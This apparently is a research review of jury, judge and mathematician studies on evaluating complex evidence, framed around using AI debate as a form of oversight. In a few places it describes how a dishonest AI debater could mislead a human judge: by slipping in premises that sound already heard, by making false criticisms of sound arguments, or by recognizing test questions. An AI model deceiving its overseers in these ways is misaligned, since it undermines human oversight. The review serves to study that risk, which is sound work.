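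Experiments with mock jurors can vary one of these dimensions while holding the others fixed. In *Effects of trial complexity on decision making*, Horowitz, ForsterLee and Brolly (1996) showed mock jurors a videotaped civil trial. They varied the amount of information, by adding plaintiffs, and how complex the witnesses' language was. With more plaintiffs, jurors assigned the defendant less blame, even though the evidence pointed the other way. Complex language did not affect their memory of the trial, but it made them less able to give larger awards to the more severely injured plaintiffs. Awards matched injuries only when there was less information and the language was simpler.

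That result makes the Jubilee Line jurors' good recall less reassuring, because people can remember the evidence and still use it badly. Memory tests can also overstate how well people remember. In *Perceptions of Case Complexity and Pre-Trial Publicity* (Flick and Platania, 2022), 200 online participants read a summary of a lawsuit over a truck crash. They recognized 96 percent of the facts that had come up in the trial, but correctly rejected only 49 percent of the plausible statements that nobody had made. A dishonest debater could exploit this by adding a premise that sounds like something the judge has already heard.

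Complex language also changed some verdicts in that study. An engineer testified for the plaintiff in either moderately or highly complex language. With the highly complex version, the odds that a participant would clear the defendant were about 2.7 times as high. But only about 24 people cleared the defendant in total, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

In *The Effects of Complexity on Jurors' Verdicts and Construction of Evidence*, Horowitz, Bordens and colleagues (2001) played versions of a civil trial to 120 mock jurors. When the evidence clearly favored the plaintiffs, technical testimony helped them by making their witnesses seem more credible. When the evidence was ambiguous, jurors who faced more information or technical language put in extra effort. They recalled more facts and came up with more alternative accounts of what had happened, but those accounts were worse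 and relied on less relevant evidence.

The difficulty of the law is harder to isolate. Civil jurors often have to decide whether a defendant is liable and, separately, how much to award. Greene describes experiments in which the severity of an injury influenced mock jurors' decisions about liability, although in theory it was relevant only to the award. Judging each question in isolation, as in Ought's experiment, would prevent this.

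### Notes, questions and verdict forms

In their 160 trials, Heuer and Penrod also randomly assigned whether jurors could take notes and whether they could submit written questions for witnesses. Questions helped jurors most with complex evidence and complex law. Heuer and Penrod compared other practices without random assignment, and found that special verdict forms helped more than comments from the trial judge, a summary of the evidence or standard instructions. With a special verdict form, the jury answers a list of specific questions instead of giving one overall decision, which is a mild kind of decomposition.

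Jurors themselves view note-taking more favorably. Most of the note-takers Cecil and colleagues interviewed found their notes very helpful. On the Jubilee Line jury, four people took especially full notes and three took few or none. One of the jurors who preferred to mark up documents showed good recall and was known among the others for being "on the ball". Notes may help people who already work that way, but not everyone.

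The Jubilee Line jurors asked many questions once they learned that they could. One estimated that he had submitted about 50 during the trial, roughly a fifth of them for the group. Some questions came too early, and later evidence would have answered them. Others were meant to hurry the lawyers along. A judge in an AI debate could also be allowed to interrupt with questions, and the field experiment suggests that this would help more than a better way of recording what each side said.

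### What agreement with the trial judge can show

If a jury has misunderstood a case, an experienced trial judge who heard the same evidence might disagree with the verdict. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel introduced this test in *The American Jury* (1966), asking 555 trial judges how they would have decided 3,576 criminal trials. The judges agreed with the jury in 78 percent of the trials. According to a report for the Federal Judicial Center, agreement was almost as high in the cases the judges considered difficult.

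Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005), in *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, repeated the test with more than 300 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 and found that judges and juries agreed 75 percent of the time. They also asked both jurors and judges to rate how complex the evidence was. The table shows how often judge and jury agreed at each level of complexity, excluding trials with hung juries.

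| Rated complexity | Evidence, rated by trial judge | Evidence, rated by jurors | Law, rated by trial judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 76% of 172 trials | 84% of 45 | 78% of 149 |
| Medium | 81% of 104 | 75% of 214 | 77% of 111 |
| High | 54% of 13 | 81% of 16 | 72% of 29 |

Eisenberg and colleagues found little sign that complexity explains disagreement. The one low agreement rate, 54 percent, comes from seven agreements in 13 trials, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 25 to 81 percent. The other rates differ too little to show a trend. But samples of this size could easily miss small effects. To detect a fall in agreement from 76 to 66 percent fairly reliably, a researcher would need about 320 simple trials and 320 complex ones. Heuer and Penrod had 160 trials in all, so their result doesn't rule out a fall of that size either.

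Agreement of 75 percent is also less impressive than it sounds, because judges and juries both favored conviction in most of the cases that Eisenberg and colleagues studied. Judges would have convicted in 81 percent of them and juries convicted in 68 percent, counting half of the deadlocked cases as convictions and half as acquittals. Two deciders who convicted at those rates but ignored the evidence would still agree in about 61 percent of cases.

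When judge and jury disagree, the jury may still have understood the evidence. In 19 percent of all the trials, the jury acquitted a defendant whom the judge would have convicted, while in only 6 percent it convicted one whom the judge would have acquitted. Eisenberg and colleagues attribute most of this gap to jurors' stricter standard of proof. A jury applying that standard may knowingly risk acquitting more guilty defendants to avoid convicting an innocent one.

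Agreement also does not show that both are right. If a trial judge and a jury each reach the correct verdict 90 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree in 82 percent of cases. If complexity lowers both accuracy rates to 80 percent, agreement falls to 68 percent, a drop that would show up in a large enough study. But the judge and jury may both believe the same misleading testimony, and then accuracy can fall while agreement stays the same. Such shared mistakes seem most likely in technical cases, because a trial judge is an expert in law but usually a layperson in engineering or accounting.

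Asking other trial participants doesn't solve the problem. In the Crown Court survey, trial judges were surprised by 4 percent of convictions and 25 percent of acquittals. Prosecution barristers considered 31 percent of jury acquittals inexplicable or against the weight of the evidence, while defense barristers said the same of 16 percent. They were not all rating the same acquittals, but a difference this large suggests that their ratings depended heavily on which side they were on.

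Jurors' confidence in their own understanding is even weaker evidence. *How Well Do Jurors Reason?* (1994) describes people who built a single story from selected evidence, ignored whatever did not fit, and tended to be very certain of their verdicts. Others compared several possible stories with the evidence, which is a better way to reason but leaves more room for doubt. A survey that used confidence to measure understanding would therefore rate the worse reasoners higher.

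### The case for juries

Defenders of the jury argue that its main strength is group deliberation, which studies of individual jurors miss. Cecil, Hans and Wiggins (1991), in *Citizen Comprehension of Difficult Issues*, reviewed the research on civil juries and found that both trial judges and jurors generally think well of how juries handle complex cases. The case studies in their review showed that jurors differed widely in competence, but that the more knowledgeable ones guided the others in deliberations. This suggests that a jury needs only a few members who can follow a difficult point, provided the rest can recognize them.

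The Jubilee Line interviews fit this account. Jurors consistently named the same four people as especially quick to grasp the evidence, and all said that discussion had improved their understanding. They mostly talked just after leaving the courtroom, when they could clear up a point or agree on a question for the trial judge. The Federal Judicial Center report adds that large, varied groups remember more between them and have more chances to catch errors. Unlike the voting considered earlier, in which each person judges a step alone, discussion can correct a mistake that most of the group would have made, though it can also spread mistakes.

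Long trials tend to lose some of the best-qualified jurors. Cecil, Lind and Bermant found that 22 percent of jurors in long trials were college graduates, compared with 32 percent in short ones. They also describe jury selection for an antitrust case against Xerox that was expected to last more than 200 days. Of the 84 people who appeared, the judge excused 48 for hardship, including everyone with managerial, supervisory, scientific or engineering experience. The lawyers then removed most of the others whose work might have been relevant. The judge still thought the remaining jurors could follow the evidence. In the telephone interviews, jurors' education was unrelated to how difficult they found the evidence, although less educated jurors might also have been less aware of what they had missed.

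A single person judging an AI argument would avoid these selection problems but lose the benefits of a group. Developers could select and pay specialists, and let several of them discuss the argument before deciding. The research on juries supports letting them discuss it, at least when some of them know the subject.

### Accuracy and length

To measure how jurors' accuracy changes with trial length, researchers would need trials with known answers and different numbers of steps. Experimenters can construct a trial in which the evidence clearly favors one side, but it has to be short. Ipsos' *Getting inside the jury room* describes what was then the largest mock jury study in the UK. Its 863 participants formed 64 juries in 2018, watched a one-hour film and deliberated for up to 90 minutes. Real trials can last for months, but researchers can rarely check whether the verdicts are correct.

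The number of days in court is also a poor measure of how long the chain of reasoning is. In the Jubilee Line case, several senior people from different companies gave much the same evidence, that documents should not have left their offices. Their testimony added hours but few steps to the reasoning, and some of it may have made the conclusion safer by supporting it independently. A two-day trial over a disputed calculation could depend on a longer chain. None of these studies counted the inferences behind a verdict.

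The surveys show that more jurors report difficulty when trials last longer. But the British figures on remembering evidence and the American figures on understanding it come from different kinds of cases and different questions, so they cannot be combined into a single curve. Each measure has only two data points, too few to tell a steady decline from a sudden one. Neither survey can show how many of the jurors who reported difficulty reached the wrong verdict.

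## What do judges and jurors do with technical evidence and opposing experts?

A short trial can still be hard to judge if a single step takes specialist knowledge. Researchers can study this difficulty more easily than the effects of a trial's length, because they can present two disagreeing experts in an hour of video and can know which of the experts' claims are correct.

### A robbery trial with DNA evidence

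In late 2003, 480 people who had come to a courthouse in Wilmington, Delaware, for jury duty watched a 70-minute film of a robbery trial and then deliberated in 60 juries of eight. The researchers adapted a real Connecticut case but made the non-DNA evidence more ambiguous, so that the verdict would depend more on the DNA. *Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) describes how well these people understood the biology.

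In the film, a masked man robs a bank, and the police find his sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood. The mitochondrial DNA in the hairs matches that of the defendant, Kevin Jones. Mitochondrial DNA lies outside the cell's nucleus, and laboratories can extract it from samples too small for the usual test of nuclear DNA. It passes only from mother to child, so everyone in the same maternal line has the same sequence, and a match can't single out one person.

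The two experts agreed that the samples matched but disagreed about how many other men would match too. An FBI analyst testified that 1 man in 5,072 would match, or about six men in the local area. A genetics professor replied for the defense that the FBI doesn't exclude a man whose sample differs at just one position, because a person can carry two slightly different versions of this DNA (heteroplasmy). Nine men in the FBI's database differed from the hairs at one position. Counting them raised the rate to 10 in 5,072, or about 57 local men. The prosecutor told the jury that heteroplasmy was irrelevant because nobody had shown that Jones had it. He was wrong, because the question was how many other men the test would fail to exclude.

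Jurors answered eight factual questions before they deliberated and again afterwards.

| Subject of the question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear DNA identifies people better | 89% | 89% |
| Mitochondrial DNA doesn't come from both parents | 84% | 89% |
| The sequence of base pairs matters | 84% | 83% |
| Mitochondria are not in the nucleus | 70% | 67% |
| Definition of heteroplasmy | 68% | 69% |
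| Definition of a match | 59% | 67% |
| The test compares about 600 base pairs | 58% | 69% |
| The match is not irrelevant just because others could match | 51% | 51% |

Deliberation raised the jurors' average score from 5.6 to 5.8 out of eight, a gain much smaller than the differences between individual jurors. Someone who guessed on every question would get about four right, so the scores may overstate what jurors understood, although they could choose "don't know" instead of guessing. Jurors with more education and more courses in science and mathematics scored higher.

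Before deliberation, 62 jurors (13 percent) answered all eight questions correctly. If mistakes had been spread randomly, only about 5 percent would have done so, which means that mistakes were concentrated among some jurors. Even so, most jurors did not know all the facts they would have needed to judge a conclusion that depended on all eight.

Jurors did better at a simple inference. Jones mentioned a half-brother who lived nearby and had the same father but a different mother. The researchers included him as a trap. Nobody in the film explained that his mitochondrial DNA would not be expected to match, so jurors had to work this out from what the experts said about inheritance. Nearly every jury discussed him, and after deliberation 90 percent of jurors ruled him out.

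Jurors had more trouble with heteroplasmy than with maternal inheritance. After deliberation, about two-thirds agreed that heteroplasmy mattered even though Jones did not have it, but in the recorded discussions several repeated the prosecutor's mistake. Heteroplasmy is the harder concept, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that a lawyer had argued for the wrong answer about it, which nobody had done on the half-brother question.

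### What the match proved

Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007), in *Statistics in the Jury Box*, examined how the same jurors interpreted the numbers. The defense lawyer argued that the match was worthless because dozens of other men could have left the hairs, and 40 percent of jurors agreed that it was entirely worthless. This argument is a fallacy, because a test that rules out 99.8 percent of men is informative even if it doesn't identify one. If the other evidence gave Jones a 10 percent chance of being the source of the hairs, the match should raise this to about 98 percent by the defense expert's figure, leaving aside laboratory errors and relatives.

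The opposite mistake is to confuse the chance that an innocent man would match with the chance that a man who matches is innocent. If 57 local men match and there is no other evidence, the chance that any one of them is innocent is 56 in 57, even though an innocent man had only a 0.2 percent chance of matching. Nobody in the film made this argument, because the researchers wanted to see whether jurors would make the mistake unprompted. Almost half of the jurors agreed that the DNA left about a 1 percent chance that someone else was the robber, but some of them could have reached that figure by sound reasoning. Kaye and colleagues roughly estimate that 16 percent made the mistake.

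These results weaken the fear that impressive numbers overwhelm jurors. They don't show that jurors naturally give such numbers too little weight, because the defense lawyer argued for the fallacy that favors the defense, while the prosecutor didn't argue for the opposite fallacy. In three earlier studies that Kaye and colleagues cite, between 7 and 17 percent of participants committed the fallacy that favors the defense.

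Some answers that look like errors may reflect reasonable doubts. Only 69 percent of jurors agreed that the test excluded at least 99 percent of the population, although both experts' figures implied that it did. In the discussions, one juror pointed out that the FBI's database might not represent the town, where a few large families could share the same DNA. Other doubts had less basis. About a quarter of jurors thought it at least somewhat likely that the samples were contaminated, although the defense had never argued this.

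Jurors who understood the DNA evidence better also thought the defendant was more likely to be guilty. Hans and colleagues asked jurors to define mitochondrial DNA. Those who wrote no correct statements put the probability of guilt at 55 percent on average, and those who wrote at least two put it at 74 percent. People may therefore discount good evidence that they can't follow, which would lead judges in an AI debate to reject correct arguments. But this is only a correlation, and better-educated jurors may just be more willing to believe prosecutors.

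### Notes, questions, a checklist and a notebook

The researchers also tested whether four aids would help. One was a checklist, which the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) reproduces. The checklist led jurors through the DNA evidence one question at a time: whether the sweatshirt was the robber's, whether the FBI had read both sequences correctly, whether the sequences matched, which expert's estimate was right, and how many local men could have left the hairs. It thus labeled each step of a short argument, in which a "no" to any of the first three questions meant that the DNA could not help identify the robber.

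The second aid was a notebook with the checklist, the experts' slides, a glossary and a witness list. Jurors in some groups could also take notes or send in questions, which DNA specialists outside the courtroom answered. *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension* (Dann, Hans and Kaye, 2004) gives the average scores out of eight for each group of ten juries.

| Aids available | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
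|---|---|---|
| None | 5.60 | 5.77 |
| Notes | 5.60 | 5.44 |
| Notes and questions | 5.51 | 5.73 |
| Notes and checklist | 5.58 | 5.90 |
| Notes and notebook | 5.88 | 6.00 |
| All four | 5.60 | 6.14 |

No group scored significantly higher than the jurors with no aids, before or after deliberation. After deliberation, jurors with all four aids scored only about a third of a question higher than those with none. Jurors with the checklist, the notebook or the full set scored significantly higher than those with only notes, by 0.5 to 0.7 of a question. But the scores of jurors with only notes fell during deliberation, perhaps by chance, which makes the other aids look better.

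Jurors rated asking questions as the best aid to understanding, but only 22 percent of those allowed to ask any did so, and the scores show no benefit. Jurors who said they had used the checklist or the notebook scored higher than those who had not, even after the researchers adjusted for education. But people who choose to use an aid may also be more attentive. Labeling the steps of an argument may help lay judges, but any effect in this trial was small.

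### Relying on the witness instead of the argument

Psychologists who study persuasion distinguish central processing, in which people examine the arguments themselves, from peripheral processing, in which they rely on signs such as the speaker's reputation, confidence or likability. People tend to use these signs when they don't care enough to examine the arguments or aren't able to. Jurors usually care, but they may not be able to examine the arguments in technical testimony.

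Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, had 54 mock jurors watch a one-hour trial in which the plaintiff claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. His expert gave the same evidence in either plain or technical language, for instance describing liver disease or "hepatomegaly", and had either excellent or more modest credentials. The defense expert always had excellent credentials and used technical language.

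| Plaintiff's expert | Technical language | Plain language |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent credentials | 91% found for plaintiff | 64% |
| Modest credentials | 64% | 83% |

An expert's better credentials brought the plaintiff more votes when the testimony was in technical language, but not when it was in plain language. With plain language, modest credentials appeared to do better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Cooper and colleagues conclude that people rely on credentials when the content is too hard to follow.

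The percentages make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The groups that heard technical language had only 12 and 16 members, so 91 and 64 percent are about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16. Cooper and colleagues report this difference as highly significant, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce one at least as large almost one time in five. The pattern was clearer in jurors' estimates of how likely PCBs were to have caused the illness. Jurors in all four groups remembered the testimony about equally well, averaging 7.3 correct answers out of 10, so a memory test would not have revealed that some of them were judging the witness rather than the argument.

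Jurors can think one witness is more expert than another without finding that witness more persuasive. In a 1992 study, 1,022 jurors at a courthouse in Cook County, Illinois, watched versions of a price-fixing trial. One expert used a statistical model to estimate the damages, and another used a concrete comparison. Jurors thought the statistical expert was more expert but less clear, and the two were about equally persuasive.

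Real jurors also take an interest in content. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) describes a study of 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors may question witnesses. The jurors asked experts 257 questions. A third were about causation, and only 5.8 percent were about credentials or experience. This shows that jurors were trying to follow the science, but they could still have relied on credentials when they couldn't follow it. They also had little need to ask about qualifications, because lawyers normally present them.

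Hans also summarizes Richard Lempert's review of 13 complex trials. Lempert judged 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. In a trade secrets case, the jurors seemed mystified by the chemistry, but nearly all of them favored verdicts that Lempert thought sensible. They could decide the case fairly without understanding the chemistry as a scientist would. Lempert's ratings are one scholar's opinion, but they suggest that technical difficulty does limited harm, because a judge may not need to understand every technical step to choose the right answer.

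### Do jurors notice flaws in a study?

A judge who can't assess a scientific result may still be able to assess how the scientists obtained it. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) describes an experiment by McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) that tested this with mock jurors. The jurors read about a sexual harassment case in which an expert had studied whether sexualized advertisements affect how men behave towards women. In the sound version of the study, some men saw sexualized advertisements and others saw neutral ones. A woman then interviewed each man without knowing which advertisements he had seen.

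The other versions each had one flaw. In one, every man saw sexualized advertisements, so the study had no control group. In another, one woman interviewed all the men who had seen sexualized advertisements and a different woman interviewed the rest, so the men might have behaved differently because of the interviewer (a confound). In the last, the interviewer knew what each man had seen, and her expectations could have influenced the results. Jurors rated the evidence lower only when the control group was missing, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts.

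McAuliff and Duckworth found the same pattern when 223 people read about a child abuse case. An expert for the defense had studied how easily children's memories can be influenced, and again people rated the study lower only when it lacked a control group. All these flaws concern method, and recognizing them takes no knowledge of harassment or memory. People can learn what a confound is in a few minutes, but most jurors did not apply the idea unprompted. In a debate, the honest debater could point out the flaw, so these experiments mainly show what a judge would miss without an opponent's help.

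### Do professional judges do better?

In 1993, the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* required American trial judges to assess scientific methods and keep unreliable expert evidence from juries. Judges can ask whether the expert's theory is falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove it wrong, and what the method's error rate is. They can also ask whether other scientists have reviewed the work and whether the field accepts it.

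Many judges did not understand these criteria. McAuliff and Duckworth cite a national survey in which Gatowski and colleagues (2001) asked state judges how they would apply the criteria. Only 5 percent clearly understood falsifiability, and only 4 percent adequately understood error rates. Most judges still supported their role as gatekeepers, and few asked the interviewers to explain the terms. In another survey, nearly 80 percent of judges said that expert testimony was rarely too technical for them.

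Explaining a concept in an interview may be harder than using it, so an experiment with a specific case is a useful check. Kovera and McAuliff (2000) gave judges a harassment study that was either sound or had one of the flaws already described. Of the judges who read the sound version, 17 percent would have admitted it as evidence, compared with 11 percent when the study had no control group, 17 percent when it had a confound and 24 percent when the interviewer's expectations could have influenced the results. The judges didn't distinguish the sound version from the flawed ones, and most would have excluded the study whether or not it was flawed.

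Training in the subject may help judges evaluate technical evidence. *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) examined appeals from American antitrust decisions made between 1996 and 2006. Parties were more likely to appeal when the case involved complex economic evidence, and less likely when the judge had basic training in economics. But an appeal doesn't prove that the judge made a mistake, and complex cases may give the losing side more to argue about. Judges who attend an economics course may also differ in other ways from those who don't. The study supports selecting judges with relevant training, but doesn't show how many more correct decisions they would make.

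### Opposing experts and cross-examination

In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court expected cross-examination and contrary evidence to protect jurors from bad science that judges admit. Debate depends on the same protection. One of Lempert's cases shows what can happen without it. Several asbestos workers sued together, and their expert testified that asbestosis, a lung disease, worsens over time. The defense called no witness to explain that its course varies. Jurors assumed that all the plaintiffs would become as ill as the sickest one and set the damages accordingly.

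Hearing from an opposing expert does not guarantee better judgment. Levett and Kovera (2008) gave members of the public a case summary in which an expert relied on either a good or a poor study. Some also received testimony from an opposing expert. According to Hans, this testimony made people more skeptical of the first expert even when the study was good, and did not help them recognize the faults of the poor study. People rated good studies somewhat higher when the opposing expert specifically criticized the method, but McAuliff and Duckworth note that the difference was only marginally significant.

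The psychologist Margaret Kovera reviews this and later work in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. She reports that an opposing expert led jurors to doubt whether scientists generally accepted the research, and then to doubt both experts. A juror in a criminal trial can respond to such doubt by acquitting, but a judge in a debate has to pick one answer, and may do so for reasons other than the evidence if both sides seem equally unreliable.

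Opposing experts had more effect in some later experiments. Hans describes one in which a defense expert canceled the effect of fingerprint evidence by saying either that the print was too poor to compare or that it excluded the defendant. General testimony about error rates in fingerprint analysis was less effective. In another experiment, an expert who described research on the limits of matching guns to bullets reduced the effect of the prosecution's firearms evidence. These results show that a rebuttal can change minds, but showing that it helps people find the truth would require comparing its effects on sound and unsound evidence.

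Kovera's review includes studies that made this comparison. In one, cross-examination by a lawyer who understood the science helped jurors notice that a study had no control group. In others, it did not help jurors notice that a psychological test gave inconsistent results, or that a study failed to measure what it was supposed to measure. An opposing expert did help when a visual demonstration showed jurors each flaw and why it undermined the conclusion. What the opponent says, and how clearly, may therefore matter more than whether there is an opponent.

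The most encouraging experiment also included group deliberation. In *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017), 192 students in 32 six-person juries listened to a trial about PCBs and cancer. One expert relied on a sound, published study of rats, while the other relied on a study that had no control group, unrealistic doses and no peer review. The experts had similar credentials and pay, and the researchers varied which side had the better study. They counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the better study.

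In every version, lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, fees and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard a lawyer expose the flaws in the weaker study. These jurors were more confident in the accurate verdict, and deliberation increased their confidence further. On a six-point scale, their rating of the stronger expert's credibility rose from 4.5 before deliberation to 5.1 afterwards, while the weaker expert's fell from about 4.5 to 3.5, so they had not become cynical about both experts. When lawyers attacked only credentials and fees, jurors who disliked effortful thinking seemed to become less accurate during deliberation, though this effect was not quite statistically significant.

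Still, only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. The others chose the wrong one or failed to agree within half an hour. A jury was also more likely to reach the accurate verdict when the members who already favored it talked more about matters such as the experts' credentials. Salerno and colleagues suggest that these points persuaded members who hadn't followed the science. Weak arguments can thus help spread a correct conclusion, and presumably a wrong one just as well.

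The experiment made the jurors' task easier than a debate would, because the lawyer exposed real flaws in the weaker study and nobody made false criticisms of the stronger one. A dishonest debater would have every reason to make false criticisms, leaving the judge to decide which criticisms were valid. In a study that Kovera describes, attorneys did criticize sound research. They questioned the design of a sound study as often as the designs of flawed ones, and 95 percent said they would try to have the testimony excluded, whatever its quality.

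Those attorneys also rarely planned to ask about the actual flaws, which suggests that many had not noticed them. Debate could bring out more flaws if AI debaters know the subject better than lawyers do. But jurors in these experiments sometimes failed to recognize a flaw even after someone pointed it out, and a more knowledgeable debater might not solve that problem.

### How can a layperson choose between experts?

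In 1901 the American judge Learned Hand asked how jurors could decide between two statements that both rest on experience foreign to their own. If they were competent to do that, they wouldn't need experts. Scott Brewer's *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998) turns this problem into an argument about justice. A juror might judge the science for themselves, test it against general standards of reasoning, study the witness's manner or compare credentials. Brewer argues that when qualified experts disagree, these methods usually give a layperson no good reason to believe one over the other. A verdict could then be right only by luck, and he thinks people in court are owed a decision based on reasons. He therefore proposes that whoever has the legal authority to decide should also understand the science.

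In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Alvin Goldman argues that laypeople can sometimes be justified in trusting one expert more than another, even though they often can't assess the experts' technical claims. He discusses five kinds of evidence they could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their past record.

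Goldman suggests that laypeople who can't judge the experts' arguments can still look at how the experts deal with each other's objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other has no reply, that is some evidence for the first expert's view. He warns that a quick, smooth reply may only show skill in debating. The experiments support both the suggestion and the warning. Jurors in Salerno and colleagues' experiment used a specific criticism well, but in Levett and Kovera's, an opposing expert mostly increased doubt. In the DNA trial, some jurors accepted the prosecutor's short but mistaken reply even though they had heard the defense expert explain why heteroplasmy mattered.

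Agreement among other experts counts only if they have judged the question at least partly for themselves. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no support to his claims. For the same reason, agreement among AI judges is worth less when they make the same mistakes. Publication in a peer-reviewed journal suggests that other experts approve of a study, though reviewers can miss flaws. According to McAuliff and Duckworth, it improved jurors' ratings of a study in one experiment but not in another.

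Cooper and colleagues tested the effect of experts' credentials, and jurors seemed to rely on them when they most needed help. That is reasonable if experts with better credentials usually give more accurate testimony, but *Differences in Expert Witness Knowledge* notes research showing that experience doesn't necessarily bring greater accuracy. Opposing experts also often have similar credentials, and in a debate between two copies of the same AI system, the credentials would be identical.

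Evidence of bias did little to help the jurors in Salerno and colleagues' experiment. The lawyers told them how much each expert earned from testifying and which side usually hired him, but these details were similar for both experts. Goldman's advice to look for bias works better when only one expert has something to gain. In a debate, both sides gain from winning, and the judge already knows this.

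Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best evidence a layperson has. Most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see on the predicted day whether the astronomer was right. None of the experiments described here gave jurors such a record. Developers could test an AI debater on questions with known answers and show the judge how often its claims were false. Such a record would be less informative about questions that nobody can check, especially if the system could recognize the test questions.

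## How do specialists check proofs and programs too long to read?

Specialists can usually judge the technical steps that confuse jurors, but mathematicians and programmers regularly have to approve work that is too long for any one person to check carefully. Mathematicians have increasingly left the checking of individual steps to computers.

### Do mathematicians agree about short proofs?

Even short proofs take judgment to check. In *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, Weber (2008) watched eight mathematicians decide whether arguments were valid, then asked them how they had done it. They sometimes rigorously proved a step themselves, but they also reasoned informally or tried examples. Examples are quick to try but can mislead. For instance, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

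Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. Those who accepted it usually kept to their verdict even after reading an objection that other mathematicians had raised. This is discouraging for debate, which relies on a judge recognizing an error once someone points it out, though some of the mathematicians who kept to their verdict may have understood the objection and thought the gap too minor to matter.

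Agreement is much higher for typical proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) report that more than 98 percent agreed about the three conventional arguments, but only 62 percent accepted one that relied on a computer and 39 percent one that relied on a picture. Two randomly chosen mathematicians would disagree about either of these almost half the time. The participants knew that these two arguments were unusual and that colleagues might see them differently.

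Mathematicians also consider who wrote a proof and who else has read it. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether the supposed author was a colleague or an undergraduate. This may be reasonable, since a gap in a colleague's proof is more likely to be one the author could easily fill. Readers may have less reason to assume this about an AI system's proof, even a fluent one.

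None of these studies shows how often mathematicians miss errors in long proofs. They measured agreement about what counts as valid, and mathematicians who largely agree that sound proofs are sound might still miss a false step. The arguments were also short enough to read in one sitting.

### Reviewing spreadsheets and programs

Researchers have measured error detection more directly in spreadsheets, where they can plant errors and count how many of them reviewers find. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, students working alone found 63 percent of the planted errors, and groups of three found 83 percent. If the errors had been equally hard to find and the students had missed them independently, three people would have found about 95 percent. Some errors were probably hard for everyone, which limits how much extra reviewers can add. The same limit applies to panels of AI judges.

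In 2009, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analyzed several hundred programs whose developers had reviewed their own work. Developers who reviewed faster removed a smaller share of the defects, even after the researchers allowed for differences in ability. Reviewing 200 lines an hour or fewer was effective, but developers working at that rate still found only somewhat more than half of the defects. Someone with a fixed amount of time has to read a longer program faster, so length can lower accuracy even when each line is no harder to judge.

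AI systems now write much of the code that people review, and telling reviewers to be especially careful with it may not achieve much. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers tracked developers' eyes as they reviewed human-written code, some of which was labelled as AI-generated. Developers looked at the code with this label for longer, but the length of their eye movements gave no sign that they were reviewing it more thoroughly. Seeing the prompt that had supposedly produced the code helped them check whether it did what its author wanted.

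*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on code by people. The reviewers may have been more careful, or the AI-generated code may have needed more correction. Neither of these studies measured what share of the errors reviewers found, so they don't show whether people are better or worse at checking AI-written code than human-written code. AI critics can also help reviewers find mistakes, but they introduce problems too.

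### Refereeing the Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 percent of the space. Samuel Ferguson and Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998, with about 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of computer programs and data.

The proof first reduces a question about infinitely many spheres to a finite number of cases. Each case is a graph, a network of points and lines that represents how a sphere's neighbors might be arranged. One computation lists all the graphs that could belong to a counterexample, and another rules them out by solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. These systems rely on a large collection of more difficult inequalities, which a computer also has to prove. A missing graph or one false inequality could mean that the proof overlooks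 a denser arrangement. The proof therefore depends on a very long series of steps that must all be correct, and people can't check most of them by hand.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to a panel of 12 referees. They held a seminar on it and checked many individual claims, some of which took weeks, and found each one correct. After about four years, their chairman, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99 percent certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The journal's editor told Hales that the referees would never be able to certify the whole proof because they had run out of energy.

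The referees' 99 percent figure was a judgment that the checks supported only indirectly. If one claim in 20 had been false, 50 random checks would have had about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. So the referees had good evidence that Hales was careful, but they would probably have missed a single false claim among thousands. They could reasonably conclude that any remaining errors were rare, but they had to rely on their understanding of the method to judge whether a rare error would be fatal.

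The full proof of the Kepler conjecture appeared in 2006. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009) included an addendum with about 13 pages on one type of graph and three pages of errata. Experts had missed errors in the argument, but they had been right about the conclusion because the errors could be repaired.

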